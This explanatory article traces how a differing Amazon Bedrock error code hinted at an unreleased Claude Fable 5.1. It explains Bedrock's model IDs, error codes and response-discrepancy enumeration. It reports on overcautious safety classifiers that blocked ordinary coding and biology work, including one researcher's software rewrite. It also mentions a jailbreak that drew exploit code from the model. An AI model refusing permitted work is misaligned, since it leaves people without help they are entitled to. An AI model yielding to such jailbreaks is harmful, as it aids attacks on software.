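# The Amazon Bedrock error that pointed to Claude Fable 5.1

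## Claude Fable 5 and Amazon Bedrock before the report

On 31 August 2026, the outlet RuntimeWire reported an error from Amazon Bedrock, the service through which Amazon rents out AI models. A request for Claude Fable 5.1, an unannounced model, had produced a different error from the one Bedrock gives for an invalid name. RuntimeWire took this as a sign that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was preparing a release. On 1 September, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1, and AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud-computing division, announced that customers could use it on Bedrock.

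### What Bedrock is and how a customer calls a model

A company that builds software on a model like Claude uses the model in someone else's data centre and pays by the amount of text processed. Its programs reach the model through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another and get answers. Bedrock offers a single API for models from many developers, including Anthropic, Meta and Mistral (LLM Reference, *Claude Fable 5 on AWS Bedrock*). Amazon also sells the Claude models through Claude Platform on AWS, which gives customers Anthropic's own platform. In its notice of the Fable 5 launch in June, AWS (2026) presented Bedrock as the route that keeps a customer's data within AWS.

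One API serves many models, so every request has to name its model with an exact text string called a model ID. AWS's documentation page *Claude Fable 5* gives the ID as `anthropic.claude-fable-5` and includes sample code for a first call. The customer first generates an API key (a secret string that identifies the account) and installs Amazon's Python library. The code then sends the model ID, a question about Bedrock's features and a limit of 1,024 tokens on the length of the answer (a token is a fragment of text, often a short word or part of a longer one). The last line prints the model's reply.

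The request goes to an endpoint, a web address that accepts requests. Bedrock has two endpoints for models, called bedrock-runtime and bedrock-mantle, and Amazon runs them in separate regions, the geographical areas into which it divides its cloud. On bedrock-runtime, a prefix to the model ID widens the choice of region. With `us.anthropic.claude-fable-5`, Amazon may handle the request in any suitable region of its US group, and with `global.anthropic.claude-fable-5`, anywhere in the world. The bedrock-mantle endpoint accepts only the model ID without a prefix.

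A model ID is text in the customer's program, so a customer can send a request naming a model that Amazon does not offer. The names also follow a pattern. Anthropic numbers its models, and a point release raises the number after the dot, as from 5 to 5.1. The model ID uses a hyphen in place of the dot. Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* lists that model, which came out later in the year, as `claude-fable-5-2` on Anthropic's own API.

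The response to a request begins with a status code, a three-digit number that indicates how the request went. A 200 means success, a 400 means a faulty request, a 403 means a refused request, and a 404 means the server did not find what was requested. These categories are coarse. When a safety filter stops a request to Fable 5, the status code is still 200, according to AWS, and the refusal appears later in the response. A 400 can also come back when the customer's code is correct. Fuentes's *How to Fix Claude Fable 5 Data Retention Error on Amazon Bedrock* describes a 400 error that Fable 5 customers get because their account lacks a data-sharing setting the model requires.

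### Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, alongside Claude Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model but was available only to vetted partners. In April, Anthropic had given an earlier model of this class, Claude Mythos Preview, only to a small group of cybersecurity defenders and makers of critical software, under a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic held models of this class back from general sale until it had safeguards it trusted, because they are very good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Nolan (2026) described the June launch as the end of that restriction in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*.

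The difference between the two products is their safeguards. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, describes classifiers, which are separate AI systems that look for signs of misuse and can stop the main model from responding. They cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means collecting a model's answers in bulk to train a competitor. When a classifier flags a request, the request falls back to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, and the user gets a notice. Anthropic expected this to happen in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and said that Fable 5 performs effectively as well as Mythos 5 in the rest.

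That 5% is an average over all users, so it is a poor guide to the experience of someone who works all day on one of the blocked subjects. Anthropic admitted that it had tuned the classifiers to catch harmless requests too. It later explained this as a safety margin, in which the classifier blocks requests that look dangerous and also those that are probably innocent but close to the boundary. Anthropic made this margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

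The AWS launch post describes the same fallback to Opus 4.8, but the documentation page describes a plain refusal and advises customers to write their programs to expect it. To use the model, Bedrock customers had to agree that Amazon could share their inputs and outputs with Anthropic, which keeps them for 30 days to look for misuse. This data leaves AWS's security boundary, so customers who had picked Bedrock to keep data inside Amazon lost that advantage for this model. Amazon opened the model to accounts in stages, depending partly on how much they already used Bedrock. On launch day, Fable 5 was on Bedrock under a public name, but some paying customers could not yet call it.

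Developers still wanted it. In its announcement, Anthropic rated Fable 5 above every model it had previously made generally available. It also cited the payments company Stripe, which reported that Fable 5 had carried out a change across 50 million lines of code in one day. Stripe estimated that a team working by hand would have needed more than two months. Anthropic was using this customer's account to promote its product, but the account suggests the kind of work people hoped to hand over. For each million tokens, Anthropic charged $10 for input and $50 for output, under half of what Mythos Preview cost.

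### From the June suspension to the August changes

The first complaint came within a day and concerned a further safeguard, which limited the model's help with developing frontier language models without telling the user. Anthropic said this affected roughly 0.03% of traffic. After a backlash, the company told Fortune (2026) that it would make the restriction visible, apologised for "the wrong tradeoff", and warned that users might see more false positives (harmless requests blocked by mistake) while it refined the classifiers.

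On Friday 12 June, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, Anthropic received a US export control directive ordering it to cut off access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the order an escalation in the American use of export controls on advanced AI.

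According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no details of the security concern, but the company understood that it involved a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets around a model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gave more details at the end of the month. Researchers at Amazon, which hosts the model on Bedrock, had found prompts that made Fable 5 identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code demonstrating how to exploit one. Anthropic objected that much weaker models could do the same. In its tests, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small models, reproduced the exploit demonstration. Anthropic was a party to the dispute, but its claim is specific enough for others with access to those models to check.

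The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) described the settlement between the company and the administration as a fragile truce. The model returned first on Anthropic's platform and apps. Anthropic promised only that it would restore access on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds as quickly as possible.

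The model also came back with a new classifier, which Anthropic had trained to block the technique in the Amazon report. By Anthropic's own figures, it blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. However, it also produced more false positives during routine coding and debugging, a large part of what developers had wanted the model for.

Rob Patro, a genomics researcher, had run into the classifiers even before that change. He maintains salmon, a widely used program that measures gene activity from RNA data. On launch day, he asked Fable 5 to plan a rewrite of salmon from the programming language C++ into Rust. He had already moved several other programs this way using Opus models, with few problems. Patro (2026) recounts in *Fable is not a useful model*, published on 7 July, that Fable 5 immediately flagged the request and offered to pass it to Opus 4.8. The task was software engineering,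 but the biological vocabulary probably set off the classifier. This is one person's experience, but it fits Anthropic's later statement that the launch version had blocked almost all biology queries on purpose.

While users argued about the safeguards, subscribers did not know how long their plans would include Fable 5. Anthropic sells Claude through monthly plans as well as by the token. From the start, it planned to remove Fable 5 from those plans on 23 June and charge for it separately until it had enough computing capacity, but the model was suspended before that date. When Fable 5 returned, subscribers could use up to half of their weekly limit on it until 7 July, a deadline Anthropic then postponed more than once. On 12 July, when Anthropic moved the deadline to 19 July, the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) wrote that OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, was winning users simply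 because of the uncertainty. OpenAI had a new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which he placed in the same class as Fable 5.

Anthropic relented within the week, and from 20 July Fable 5 became a permanent part of its more expensive plans, Max and Team Premium, still for up to half of the weekly limit. Users of the $20 Pro plan and of standard Team seats got a one-time credit of $100 and would pay by use after that. Willison (2026), in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, thought competition had made the original plan untenable, because few people would pay $100 or $200 a month for a subscription without Anthropic's best model. The Decoder's *Anthropic slashes Claude Fable 5 limits in Max and Team Premium* was more critical, because a temporary bonus that had raised the weekly limits by half ended on the same day. The amount of Fable 5 in a Max plan therefore fell from 75% to 50% of the normal weekly limit.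 The arrangement lasted, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable models on your plan* applies the same rule to the later Fable models.

Anthropic loosened Fable 5's biology safeguards on 7 August. It reported in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that the update had cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its testing. Anthropic had rewritten the rules for what the classifier should block, describing harmless uses in detail, and retrained the classifier on new data. Questions about lab results, symptoms or school biology would now mostly go through, but questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design would not. Anthropic said Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

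### Why developers expected a successor

By then Fable 5 was no longer clearly the best model Anthropic sold. The biology requests it blocked now went to Claude Opus 5, a newer model from the cheaper Opus line. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, described Opus 5 as less expensive to run than Fable 5 and better at many tasks, with a higher score on a test of multi-step information search. This made Fable 5 an obvious candidate for an update. It also faced competition from GPT-5.6 Sol, which cost a third as much, according to The Decoder. Anthropic had said in the June announcement that more capable models would arrive "in the coming months".

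The name Fable 5.1 came from rumours, which CometAPI, a company that sells access to AI models, collected in a blog post. On 26 July, Lumina, an account that tracks such leaks, posted that Fable 5.1 was coming at the same price as Fable 5, with an emphasis on long tasks. Andrew Curran, another commentator, wrote that the model seemed ready and that Anthropic was holding it back to time it against OpenAI's next major release. Other reports from the same days said that Anthropic's staff were already using it and gave August as the target. This is not strong evidence, because it is second-hand and CometAPI gains from interest in new models. But the post does show that the name was public about five weeks before 31 August. Anyone who had seen the name and knew Fable 5's ID could work out that the new model's ID on Bedrock would probably be `anthropic.claude-fable-5-1`.

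## What the post and the report said

RuntimeWire's article was headlined "A Bedrock error suggests Anthropic is staging Claude Fable 5.1". Staging means setting up a model on a service before customers may use it. The article carried the byline of Ryan Merket, who runs the site, and cited a post on X by the account synthwavedd as its primary source.

RuntimeWire reported that a request to Bedrock for the unlisted model ID `anthropic.claude-fable-5-1` now produced a 404 ("not found") error, while requests with made-up Anthropic IDs produced a 400 error with the message that "the provided model identifier is invalid". Amazon offered customers no model under any of these names, so an outsider might have expected the same error for all of them.

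The only observation is that the two errors differed. The rest is inference: that Bedrock had some record of Fable 5.1, that the record existed because someone was setting the model up, and that a release would follow. The headline adds the inference that Anthropic was doing the staging. Bedrock belongs to Amazon and the error came from Amazon's servers, so the error could not show which company's staff had done the work.

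RuntimeWire hedged all this. It called the error a "narrow clue", wrote that preparations "may be underway", and used "suggests" in the headline.

RuntimeWire's use of "now" implies that Bedrock's response to the Fable 5.1 ID had changed. Comparing that ID with made-up IDs takes a few requests on a single day, but showing a change also requires an earlier request with the same ID. A recent change would be the more interesting finding, because it would mean that someone had altered something on Bedrock shortly before. However, it is unclear when anyone had last sent this ID and received the invalid-ID error.

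### When it happened

The post can be dated to the second from its number, 2094453924031832081. X uses a numbering format called Snowflake, which dates from when the company was still Twitter. In binary, the last 22 digits of a post's number identify the machine that issued it and separate posts from the same millisecond. The digits before them count the milliseconds since a starting point in November 2010. Dividing by 2^22 (4,194,304) and dropping the remainder leaves only that count. Adding 1,288,834,974,657 converts it to milliseconds since the start of 1970, the usual starting point for computer clocks:

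2,094,453,924,031,832,081 ÷ 4,194,304 = 499,356,728,561 (remainder dropped)

499,356,728,561 + 1,288,834,974,657 = 1,788,191,703,218 milliseconds

That is 20,696 whole days, which gives 31 August 2026, plus 57,303 seconds, which gives 15:55:03 UTC. So synthwavedd posted just before 9 a.m. in California.

A post from the following day can be used to check the method. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the software blogger paddo (2026) links to this post, an announcement by ClaudeDevs, an Anthropic account for developers, and gives its time as 11:13 a.m. Pacific. The same calculation on the post's number, 2094851229734277228, gives 18:13:48 UTC, which is 11:13:48 a.m. Pacific.

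The launch time is a little less certain. paddo puts it at 11:03 a.m. Pacific (18:03 UTC) on 1 September. Ten minutes later, ClaudeDevs was describing the model's work in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. *Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are here* (Birchler, 2026), a blog post that links to Anthropic's announcement, is timestamped 18:27:24 UTC. These two posts show that the model had launched by the time they appeared, but they cannot confirm the exact minute.

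| Time (UTC) | Time (Pacific) | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 31 August, 15:55:03 | 8:55 a.m. | synthwavedd posts on X |
| 31 August, 16:41:55 | 9:41 a.m. | RuntimeWire's article is stamped |
| 1 September, 18:03 | 11:03 a.m. | Anthropic releases Fable 5.1, according to paddo |
| 1 September, 18:13:48 | 11:13 a.m. | ClaudeDevs announces the model in Claude Code |
| 1 September, 18:27:24 | 11:27 a.m. | Birchler links to the announcement |

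The post therefore preceded the launch by about 26 hours, and RuntimeWire's article followed the post by 47 minutes. The test requests may have been sent well before the post. AWS announced the model on Bedrock on 1 September, but the hour is unknown, so it is not clear when the 404 error stopped and the model began working.

### What kind of outlet RuntimeWire is

An AI system produces RuntimeWire's stories. Forty-seven minutes would be fast for a human reporter, who would have to notice the post, test the claim and ask two companies about it. *When an AI news site breaks a story* (Roush, 2026), published less than three weeks earlier, quoted a Wired article in which Kate Knibbs called RuntimeWire an AI newsroom without any human writers. Merket, a serial entrepreneur, operates the site and puts his name on its stories.

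Knibbs was particularly interested because RuntimeWire had published a story from the Mandalay Bay convention centre more than three hours before Wired, although it had nobody there. Merket told her that he had been "moving really fast" because he knew reporters in the audience were after the same story. So he was personally involved in at least that article, even if he did not write it in the usual sense.

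This makes the byline on the Bedrock article weak evidence that a person checked the claim. An AI newsroom could send its own requests to Bedrock, and so could Merket, but it is unclear whether either did. If neither did, the article adds an explanation and some caveats to synthwavedd's post, but both rest on the same test and are not independent sources.

### The rewritten article

After the launch, RuntimeWire rewrote the article at the same web address, so old links now open the later version. A news search for the original headline still shows the opening of the first version.

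RuntimeWire updated its story, as news sites often do, but the update replaced a prediction with an article written after the outcome was known. A reader who finds only the new version cannot tell how confident RuntimeWire was on 31 August, so the surviving headline and opening of the original matter. The X post's number also dates RuntimeWire's source to the day before the launch, without relying on anything the site later changed.

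### What remains unknown about the test

The endpoint that received the requests is unknown. AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1*, the documentation page for the new model, lists both of Bedrock's endpoints, bedrock-runtime and bedrock-mantle, so it doesn't help identify the one used. The region is also unknown, and Amazon could have set the model up in one region before another. For a fair comparison, the Fable 5.1 request and the made-up ones should have gone to the same endpoint in the same region, with the same prefix or none.

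The type of account used for the test also matters. Amazon had opened Fable 5 to customers in stages, so two accounts could have had different access to the same model. Any customer could have seen the 404 if the test came from an ordinary account, but an account with early access to unreleased models might have received a response that other customers would not. There is no sign of which kind was used.

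Status codes indicate only the general type of error, and the accompanying message usually narrows the problem down. RuntimeWire identified the error behind the 400 for the made-up IDs. The most useful missing detail would be the message that came with the 404 for the Fable 5.1 ID.

It is also unclear whether anyone else repeated the test in the 26 hours before the launch. Nobody can repeat it under the same conditions now that Fable 5.1 has been released. Amazon could settle the question from its records, but it is not known whether Amazon or Anthropic ever commented on the error.

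## How Bedrock checks a model ID and which errors it returns

Amazon's documentation describes the checks Bedrock makes on a request and the errors it returns when one fails, but not the order of the checks. Engineers who ran into these errors have published their requests and Bedrock's responses, from which we can infer part of the order.

### The parts of a model ID

In `anthropic.claude-fable-5`, the part before the dot is the provider, the company that made the model. The part after it combines the brand (Claude), the family (Fable) and the version number (5). A family is a product line, and Anthropic's others include Opus, Sonnet and Haiku.

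Older IDs were longer. The ID of Claude 3 Opus was `anthropic.claude-3-opus-20240229-v1:0`, which adds a date, 29 February 2024, and the suffix `-v1:0`. The IDs in Anthropic's *Claude on Amazon Bedrock (Opus 4.6 and earlier)* show that these additions disappeared gradually:

| Model | ID on bedrock-runtime |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | `anthropic.claude-3-7-sonnet-20250219-v1:0` |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | `anthropic.claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929-v1:0` |
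| Claude Opus 4.6 | `anthropic.claude-opus-4-6-v1` |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | `anthropic.claude-sonnet-4-6` |
| Claude Fable 5 | `anthropic.claude-fable-5` |

The date made an unreleased model's ID harder to guess. Someone who expected a model within three months would have had about 90 dates to try, but a short program could try them all, so the date only slowed guessing. Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 have short IDs without a date, like Fable 5's, so by August 2026 a first guess at Fable 5.1's ID was likely to be right.

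One model can also have different IDs on Bedrock's two endpoints. Claude Haiku 4.5 has a dated ID on bedrock-runtime, but its ID on bedrock-mantle is `anthropic.claude-haiku-4-5`, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Amazon Bedrock*.

Besides `us.` and `global.`, Bedrock has region prefixes for Europe, Japan and Asia-Pacific. An ID with a prefix belongs to an inference profile, a separate record of the regions that may handle the request. Under the US profile for Fable 5.1, a request that arrives in Northern Virginia can run there or in Ohio or Oregon.

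Some models work on bedrock-runtime only through a profile. A request with Sonnet 4.5's unprefixed ID fails with a 400 error and an instruction to use a profile. Fable 5 did not have this restriction in Northern Virginia, but AWS lists no region where bedrock-runtime offers Fable 5.1 without a profile. If Bedrock handles Fable 5.1 like Sonnet 4.5, the unprefixed ID in RuntimeWire's report would have failed on bedrock-runtime even after the launch.

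### The two endpoints

Both endpoints use the same engine, called Mantle, according to AWS's *Inference endpoints supported by Amazon Bedrock*. Both accept request formats designed by OpenAI and Anthropic, but only bedrock-runtime accepts Amazon's own formats, InvokeModel and Converse.

AWS's *Regional availability by endpoints* lists bedrock-runtime in every region that has Bedrock, but bedrock-mantle in only some of them. Anthropic requires new customers to submit a form describing how they plan to use its models, but AWS's *Request access to models* says customers who use bedrock-mantle are exempt.

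For anyone testing model IDs, the most important difference between the endpoints is how they respond to an unknown ID. LiteLLM is a tool that connects programs to many AI services. Its documentation, *Amazon Bedrock Mantle*, warns that bedrock-mantle returns a 404 for an ID with the `us.` prefix.

| | bedrock-runtime | bedrock-mantle |
|---|---|---|
| Regions | All regions with Bedrock | Some of them |
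| IDs with a region prefix | Accepted | 404 error |
| Permission the customer needs | `bedrock:InvokeModel` | `bedrock-mantle:CreateInference` |
| Anthropic's use-case form | Required | Not required |
| Response to an unavailable ID | 400 (invalid ID) or 404 (could not resolve) | 404 (does not exist) |
| Wrong data-retention setting | 400 error | Model has the status "unavailable" |

Classmethod, a Japanese IT company that resells Claude, saw the difference on 1 July, the day Fable 5 returned from its suspension. Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) reports that the model's `us.` ID worked on bedrock-runtime in Northern Virginia. The tester then tried four forms of the ID and five regions on bedrock-mantle, and every attempt returned a 404 with the message that the model "does not exist".

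One of the four forms was `claude-fable-5`, which isn't a normal Bedrock ID because it has no provider. It produced the same error as the correct ID, which suggests that bedrock-mantle returns this 404 for any name it doesn't have. If synthwavedd's Fable 5.1 request went to bedrock-mantle and the made-up IDs went to bedrock-runtime, the reported difference could have appeared without any hidden model.

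Four days later, bedrock-mantle no longer returned a 404 for the model. Classmethod's *I Found That Claude Fable 5 Can Now Be Called via Bedrock* (2026) shows a record of the model on that endpoint with the status "unavailable". The model worked once the tester changed the account's data-retention setting. In this case, the change from a 404 to another response did mean that Amazon had made the model available on the endpoint, although the model was already public.

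The record also contains a creation time of midnight UTC on 1 June 2026 (Unix timestamp 1780272000), eight days before Fable 5 launched and a month before bedrock-mantle returned the "does not exist" error. Exactly midnight looks like a date someone entered by hand, so it is poor evidence of when the record first appeared.

### A request, step by step

When a customer sends an InvokeModel request for a Claude model to bedrock-runtime in Northern Virginia, the URL contains the region, followed by `/model/`, the model ID and `/invoke`.

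AWS's *InvokeModel* limits a model ID to 2,048 characters and requires it to match a pattern. An ordinary ID has up to 63 lower-case letters, digits or hyphens, then a dot, then more of the same characters. It can also contain another dot or a colon, which older IDs need for their `:0` ending. Another part of the pattern accepts almost any combination of letters, digits, hyphens, dots and colons.

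The pattern specifies only the format of an ID, so it matches `anthropic.claude-fable-5-1` and would also match an invented name such as `anthropic.claude-banana-7`. If the made-up IDs in the reported test matched the pattern, the format check cannot explain why they produced a different error.

Policies in an AWS account determine what each user may do. A company with many accounts can also set a service control policy, which overrides the permissions within them. If a policy forbids the request, Bedrock returns a 403 error containing the forbidden action and the requested resource.

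These errors hint at the order of Bedrock's checks. In Classmethod's August test, described below, a request used the prefixed ID `us.openai.gpt-5.6-luna`. When a service control policy blocked the request, the error contained the full ID. When Amazon had not opened the model to the account, the error contained only `openai.gpt-5.6-luna`. Bedrock may therefore check permissions on the profile first, then find the model behind it, and then check whether the account may use that model. Alternatively, the second message may simply leave out the prefix.

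It is less clear whether Bedrock checks permissions before it looks for the profile or model. A user without permission could test this by sending a made-up ID. A 403 would suggest that the permission check comes first, and an invalid-ID error would suggest that the lookup does. The order may also vary, because a policy can block one of the regions a profile sends requests to, and Bedrock has to know the destination before applying that rule.

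**Lookup and region.** Bedrock has to match the ID to a model or profile, and the result depends on the region. The engineer amixedcolor (2025), in *BedrockでモデルIDが合っているのに「The provided model identifier is invalid」と出てしまう*, described three attempts to use Claude Sonnet 4.5:

1. The unprefixed ID returned a 400 error with the instruction to use a profile.
2. The ID with the Japanese prefix `jp.`, sent to Northern Virginia, returned the invalid-ID error.
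3. The same `jp.` ID, sent to Tokyo, worked.

The ID in the second attempt was correct and only the region was wrong, so an invalid-ID error doesn't show that a name is made up. In the first attempt, Bedrock recommended a profile, which it could do only if it recognised the model or at least the kind of ID.

Bedrock may look up the model ID a second time for newer Claude models. Anthropic says that bedrock-runtime requests for Fable 5 and several other recent models run on the same infrastructure as bedrock-mantle. If a name were registered in bedrock-runtime but not in the system behind it, the customer might get a 404, while a name registered in neither would get a 400. This is speculation, but it would fit the reported errors.

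The first time an account uses a model from an outside company, Bedrock starts a subscription automatically. This can take up to 15 minutes, and requests may succeed in the meantime. If the account lacks a valid payment method or the right permissions, the subscription fails and later requests return a 403, so a request that worked at first can fail a few minutes later.

Bedrock also requires accounts to submit Anthropic's use-case form, and the sources disagree about which error it returns when they haven't. AWS's page on model access says missing prerequisites cause an AccessDeniedException (403). But Classmethod's *Bedrock で Anthropic にユースケースを送信する方法を教えてください* (2025) quotes a ResourceNotFoundException (404) for an account that had not submitted the form. Amazon may have changed the error since then, or may use both. Either way, a 404 from Bedrock does not always mean that a model is missing.

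Customers accepted Fable 5's data-sharing condition through a setting called the retention mode. Bedrock uses the project's mode if one is set, then the account's, then the model's default. Fuentes found that Bedrock rejected Fable 5 requests under the default mode before the model processed any text. She had to change the setting in two places before the model became available.

The setting also applies separately in each region, according to AWS's *Data retention*. This probably explains an error that Classmethod could not identify on 1 July. The tester had set the retention mode in Northern Virginia in June, but a request from Tokyo through the global profile failed because the mode was "default".

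That error began with "The model returned the following errors", which suggests that the retention check happens after Bedrock has found the model and passed the request on. It also shows that bedrock-runtime can relay errors from further inside the service, as it would have to if there were a second lookup.

### The errors and their documented causes

The table combines Amazon's reference documentation, the tests above and AWS's *How do I troubleshoot InvokeModel API errors in Amazon Bedrock?*, a help page reviewed in September 2026. All the errors in the table can occur on bedrock-runtime, except the one from bedrock-mantle.

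| Status | Error type | Wording | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | ValidationException | "The provided model identifier is invalid" | Wrong ID, or model not available in the region |
| 400 | ValidationException | "with on-demand throughput isn't supported" | Model needs an inference profile |
| 400 | ValidationException | "data retention mode 'default' is not available for this model" | Wrong retention mode |
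| 400 | ValidationException | "Operation not allowed" | Security restriction on the account |
| 403 | AccessDeniedException | "is not authorized to perform: bedrock:InvokeModel" | Missing permission, or a policy that forbids the request |
| 403 | AccessDeniedException | "is not available for this account" | Amazon has not opened the model to the account |
| 404 | ResourceNotFoundException | "Could not resolve the foundation model from the provided model identifier" | Wrong ID, or model not available in the region |
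| 404 | ResourceNotFoundException | "Model use case details have not been submitted for this account" | Missing use-case form |
| 404 | not_found_error (bedrock-mantle) | "The model … does not exist" | Model not available on that endpoint, or wrong form of ID |

On its help page, AWS attributes the invalid-ID error and the "could not resolve" error to the same configuration issues. For both, it recommends checking that the model is available in the region and that the ID is correct. It does not explain when Bedrock returns each error.

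In its InvokeModel reference, AWS defines a ValidationException (400) as input that breaks Bedrock's constraints. A ResourceNotFoundException (404) means that Bedrock could not find a resource with the specified ARN (Amazon Resource Name, the full internal name of something on AWS). Bedrock may return a 400 when it cannot turn the ID into an ARN, and a 404 when it has the ARN but finds nothing usable there. If so, a 404 would mean the ID had passed a step that a made-up ID would fail. However, Amazon doesn't describe the process this way, and the definitions are broad enough to allow other explanations.

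Amazon also uses the 400 error for very different problems. AWS's *How do I resolve validation exceptions in Amazon Bedrock?* lists as causes malformed requests, text that is too long and customers being in countries where Anthropic does not offer its models. It also lists missing permissions, which the InvokeModel reference assigns to the 403 error.

Bedrock also has an error called ModelNotReadyException, with status code 429, which means a model "is not ready to serve inference requests". The reported code for Fable 5.1 was 404, so it was a different error, although the name ModelNotReadyException seems to fit a model that Amazon is still setting up. Either Bedrock does not use this error for unreleased models or Fable 5.1 was not in that state.

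### Classmethod's test with GPT-5.6

On 30 August, the day before RuntimeWire's article, Classmethod published a more systematic test of Bedrock's errors, *Investigating the Cause of access_denied Errors with GPT-5.6 on Amazon Bedrock* (2026). It examined whether a customer could tell from an error alone why Bedrock had refused a request. The test used GPT-5.6 Luna, a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 already public on Bedrock.

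The test compared the errors returned when Amazon had not opened the model to the account with those returned when a service control policy blocked all use of Bedrock. The tester created this policy for the experiment and sent requests by five routes, all in Northern Virginia. The same requests worked before the policy was in place and after the tester removed it, so the policy caused the second set of errors.

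| Route | Model not open to the account | Policy blocks Bedrock |
|---|---|---|
| bedrock-mantle, OpenAI format | 401 | 403 |
| bedrock-runtime, OpenAI format, `us.` ID | 403 | 401 |
| bedrock-runtime, OpenAI format, `global.` ID | 403 | 401 |
| bedrock-runtime, Converse, `us.` ID | 403 | 403 |
| bedrock-runtime, InvokeModel, `us.` ID | 403 | 403 |

A 401 normally means that the server has not accepted the sender's credentials, but the credentials were not the problem in either case. On the three routes that use OpenAI's format, the status codes for the two causes were reversed from one endpoint to the other. On the other two routes, both causes gave a 403. The error type was the same for both causes on every route, so it did not help tell them apart either.

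The two errors differed only in their message text. The policy error included the words "explicit deny in a service control policy" and the policy's ARN. The other error included the words "is not available for this account", referring to the model.

The tester also tried Amazon's tool for checking whether an account can use a model. It reports on the agreement, the account's authorisation, its entitlement and the region. At first, only the agreement was missing. After the tester accepted it, all four results were normal but requests still failed, so the tool did not cover every condition for access. Amazon opened the model the day after the tester contacted support.

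This small test covered one model in one region and did not include an unannounced model. It is still a useful comparison because Classmethod knew that GPT-5.6 existed on Bedrock and that the account could not use it. The errors were 401 and 403, never 404, so the 404 reported for Fable 5.1 doesn't look like the error for a launched model that Amazon has yet to open to a particular customer.

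## Why a different error can reveal an unannounced model

If a system returns one error for almost every wrong name and another for one particular name, it may have that name on record. Security engineers call this a response discrepancy, a difference between two errors that lets an outsider learn something the system was meant to hide. RuntimeWire based its interpretation of the Bedrock test on this idea.

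### Response discrepancy

The usual example is a login page. MITRE's *CWE-204*, the entry on response discrepancy in a public catalogue of software flaws, includes a short program that checks a username and then a password. The program returns "Login Failed - unknown username" if the username doesn't exist and "Login Failed - incorrect password" if only the password is wrong. An attacker can therefore try usernames until the second message appears, and then needs only the password to log in.

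WordPress, a program for running websites, had a login page like this in 2018. In *Security problem*, d0rkpress (2018) complained that the page gave different errors for a wrong password and a nonexistent account. The developers closed the complaint as a duplicate. WordPress's handbook already had a section on why the project does not treat disclosing usernames as a security issue. OWASP's *Testing for Account Enumeration and Guessable User Account (OTG-IDENT-004)*, a guide for security testers, attributes such leaks to either misconfiguration or a deliberate design decision.

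The same method works for things other than accounts. In one of MITRE's real cases, a version control program's error messages let outsiders work out which files existed on a server. In all these cases the outsider has to supply the name, so the method can only confirm a guess. For Fable 5.1, the guess came from July's rumours and Fable 5's ID.

Bedrock's 400 for made-up IDs is like the login page's "unknown username", and its 404 for Fable 5.1 is like "incorrect password". However, the login messages include the reason in words, while RuntimeWire reported only a number for Fable 5.1.

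### What a 404 can mean

A server can return a 404 for a model that exists. The RFC Editor's *HTTP Semantics*, the standard for status codes, defines a 404 as meaning that the server did not find the resource or "is not willing to disclose that one exists". A server would normally refuse a forbidden request with a 403, but that confirms the resource exists, so the standard lets the server return a 404 instead. A 404 also doesn't indicate whether the absence is temporary or permanent.

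The Queensland Government's *HTTP status references* recommends returning a 403 if the user is allowed to know that a restricted resource exists, and a 404 if not. Programmers don't all follow such a rule. In a Twitter poll included in API Handyman's *Choosing HTTP status codes Series*, 54% of respondents would return a 403 when someone requests a thing that exists but belongs to someone else, while 24% would return a 404 and 24% a 401. We therefore can't infer much about what happened inside Bedrock from the 404 alone. The evidence is that made-up IDs returned a 400 instead.

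That contrast also makes it unlikely that Amazon chose the 404 to hide Fable 5.1. A 404 hides a name only if nonexistent names also return one. On a service that returns a 400 for unknown names, a 404 makes the hidden name stand out. The two codes more likely came from different steps in Bedrock's handling of a request, and probably nobody had considered what an outsider could learn by comparing them.

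### How a provider can remove the difference

For the login page, MITRE recommends a single message for both failures: "Login Failed - incorrect username or password". The advice from ZAP, a tool that scans websites for security flaws, also rules out any difference in the page title, page contents, headers (the technical information sent with a response) or redirects. On Bedrock, the equivalent would be an identical status code, error type and message, with no headers that reveal the difference.

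Even identical error messages may not hide a model, because one response can take longer than the other. MITRE's *CWE-203*, a broader entry covering every kind of observable difference, includes a file server whose response time differed when a username existed. If Bedrock looked up Fable 5.1 in two places and a made-up name in only one, a patient tester might be able to measure the extra time. One remedy is to add delays so that every request takes equally long.

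Amazon could avoid most of this work by making the lookup skip any model the account is not supposed to see. The Fable 5.1 ID would then fail at the same step as a made-up ID, with the same error and in about the same time. Alternatively, engineers could test the model under a code name and add the public name only at launch, but then the public name would get its first real test when customers start using it.

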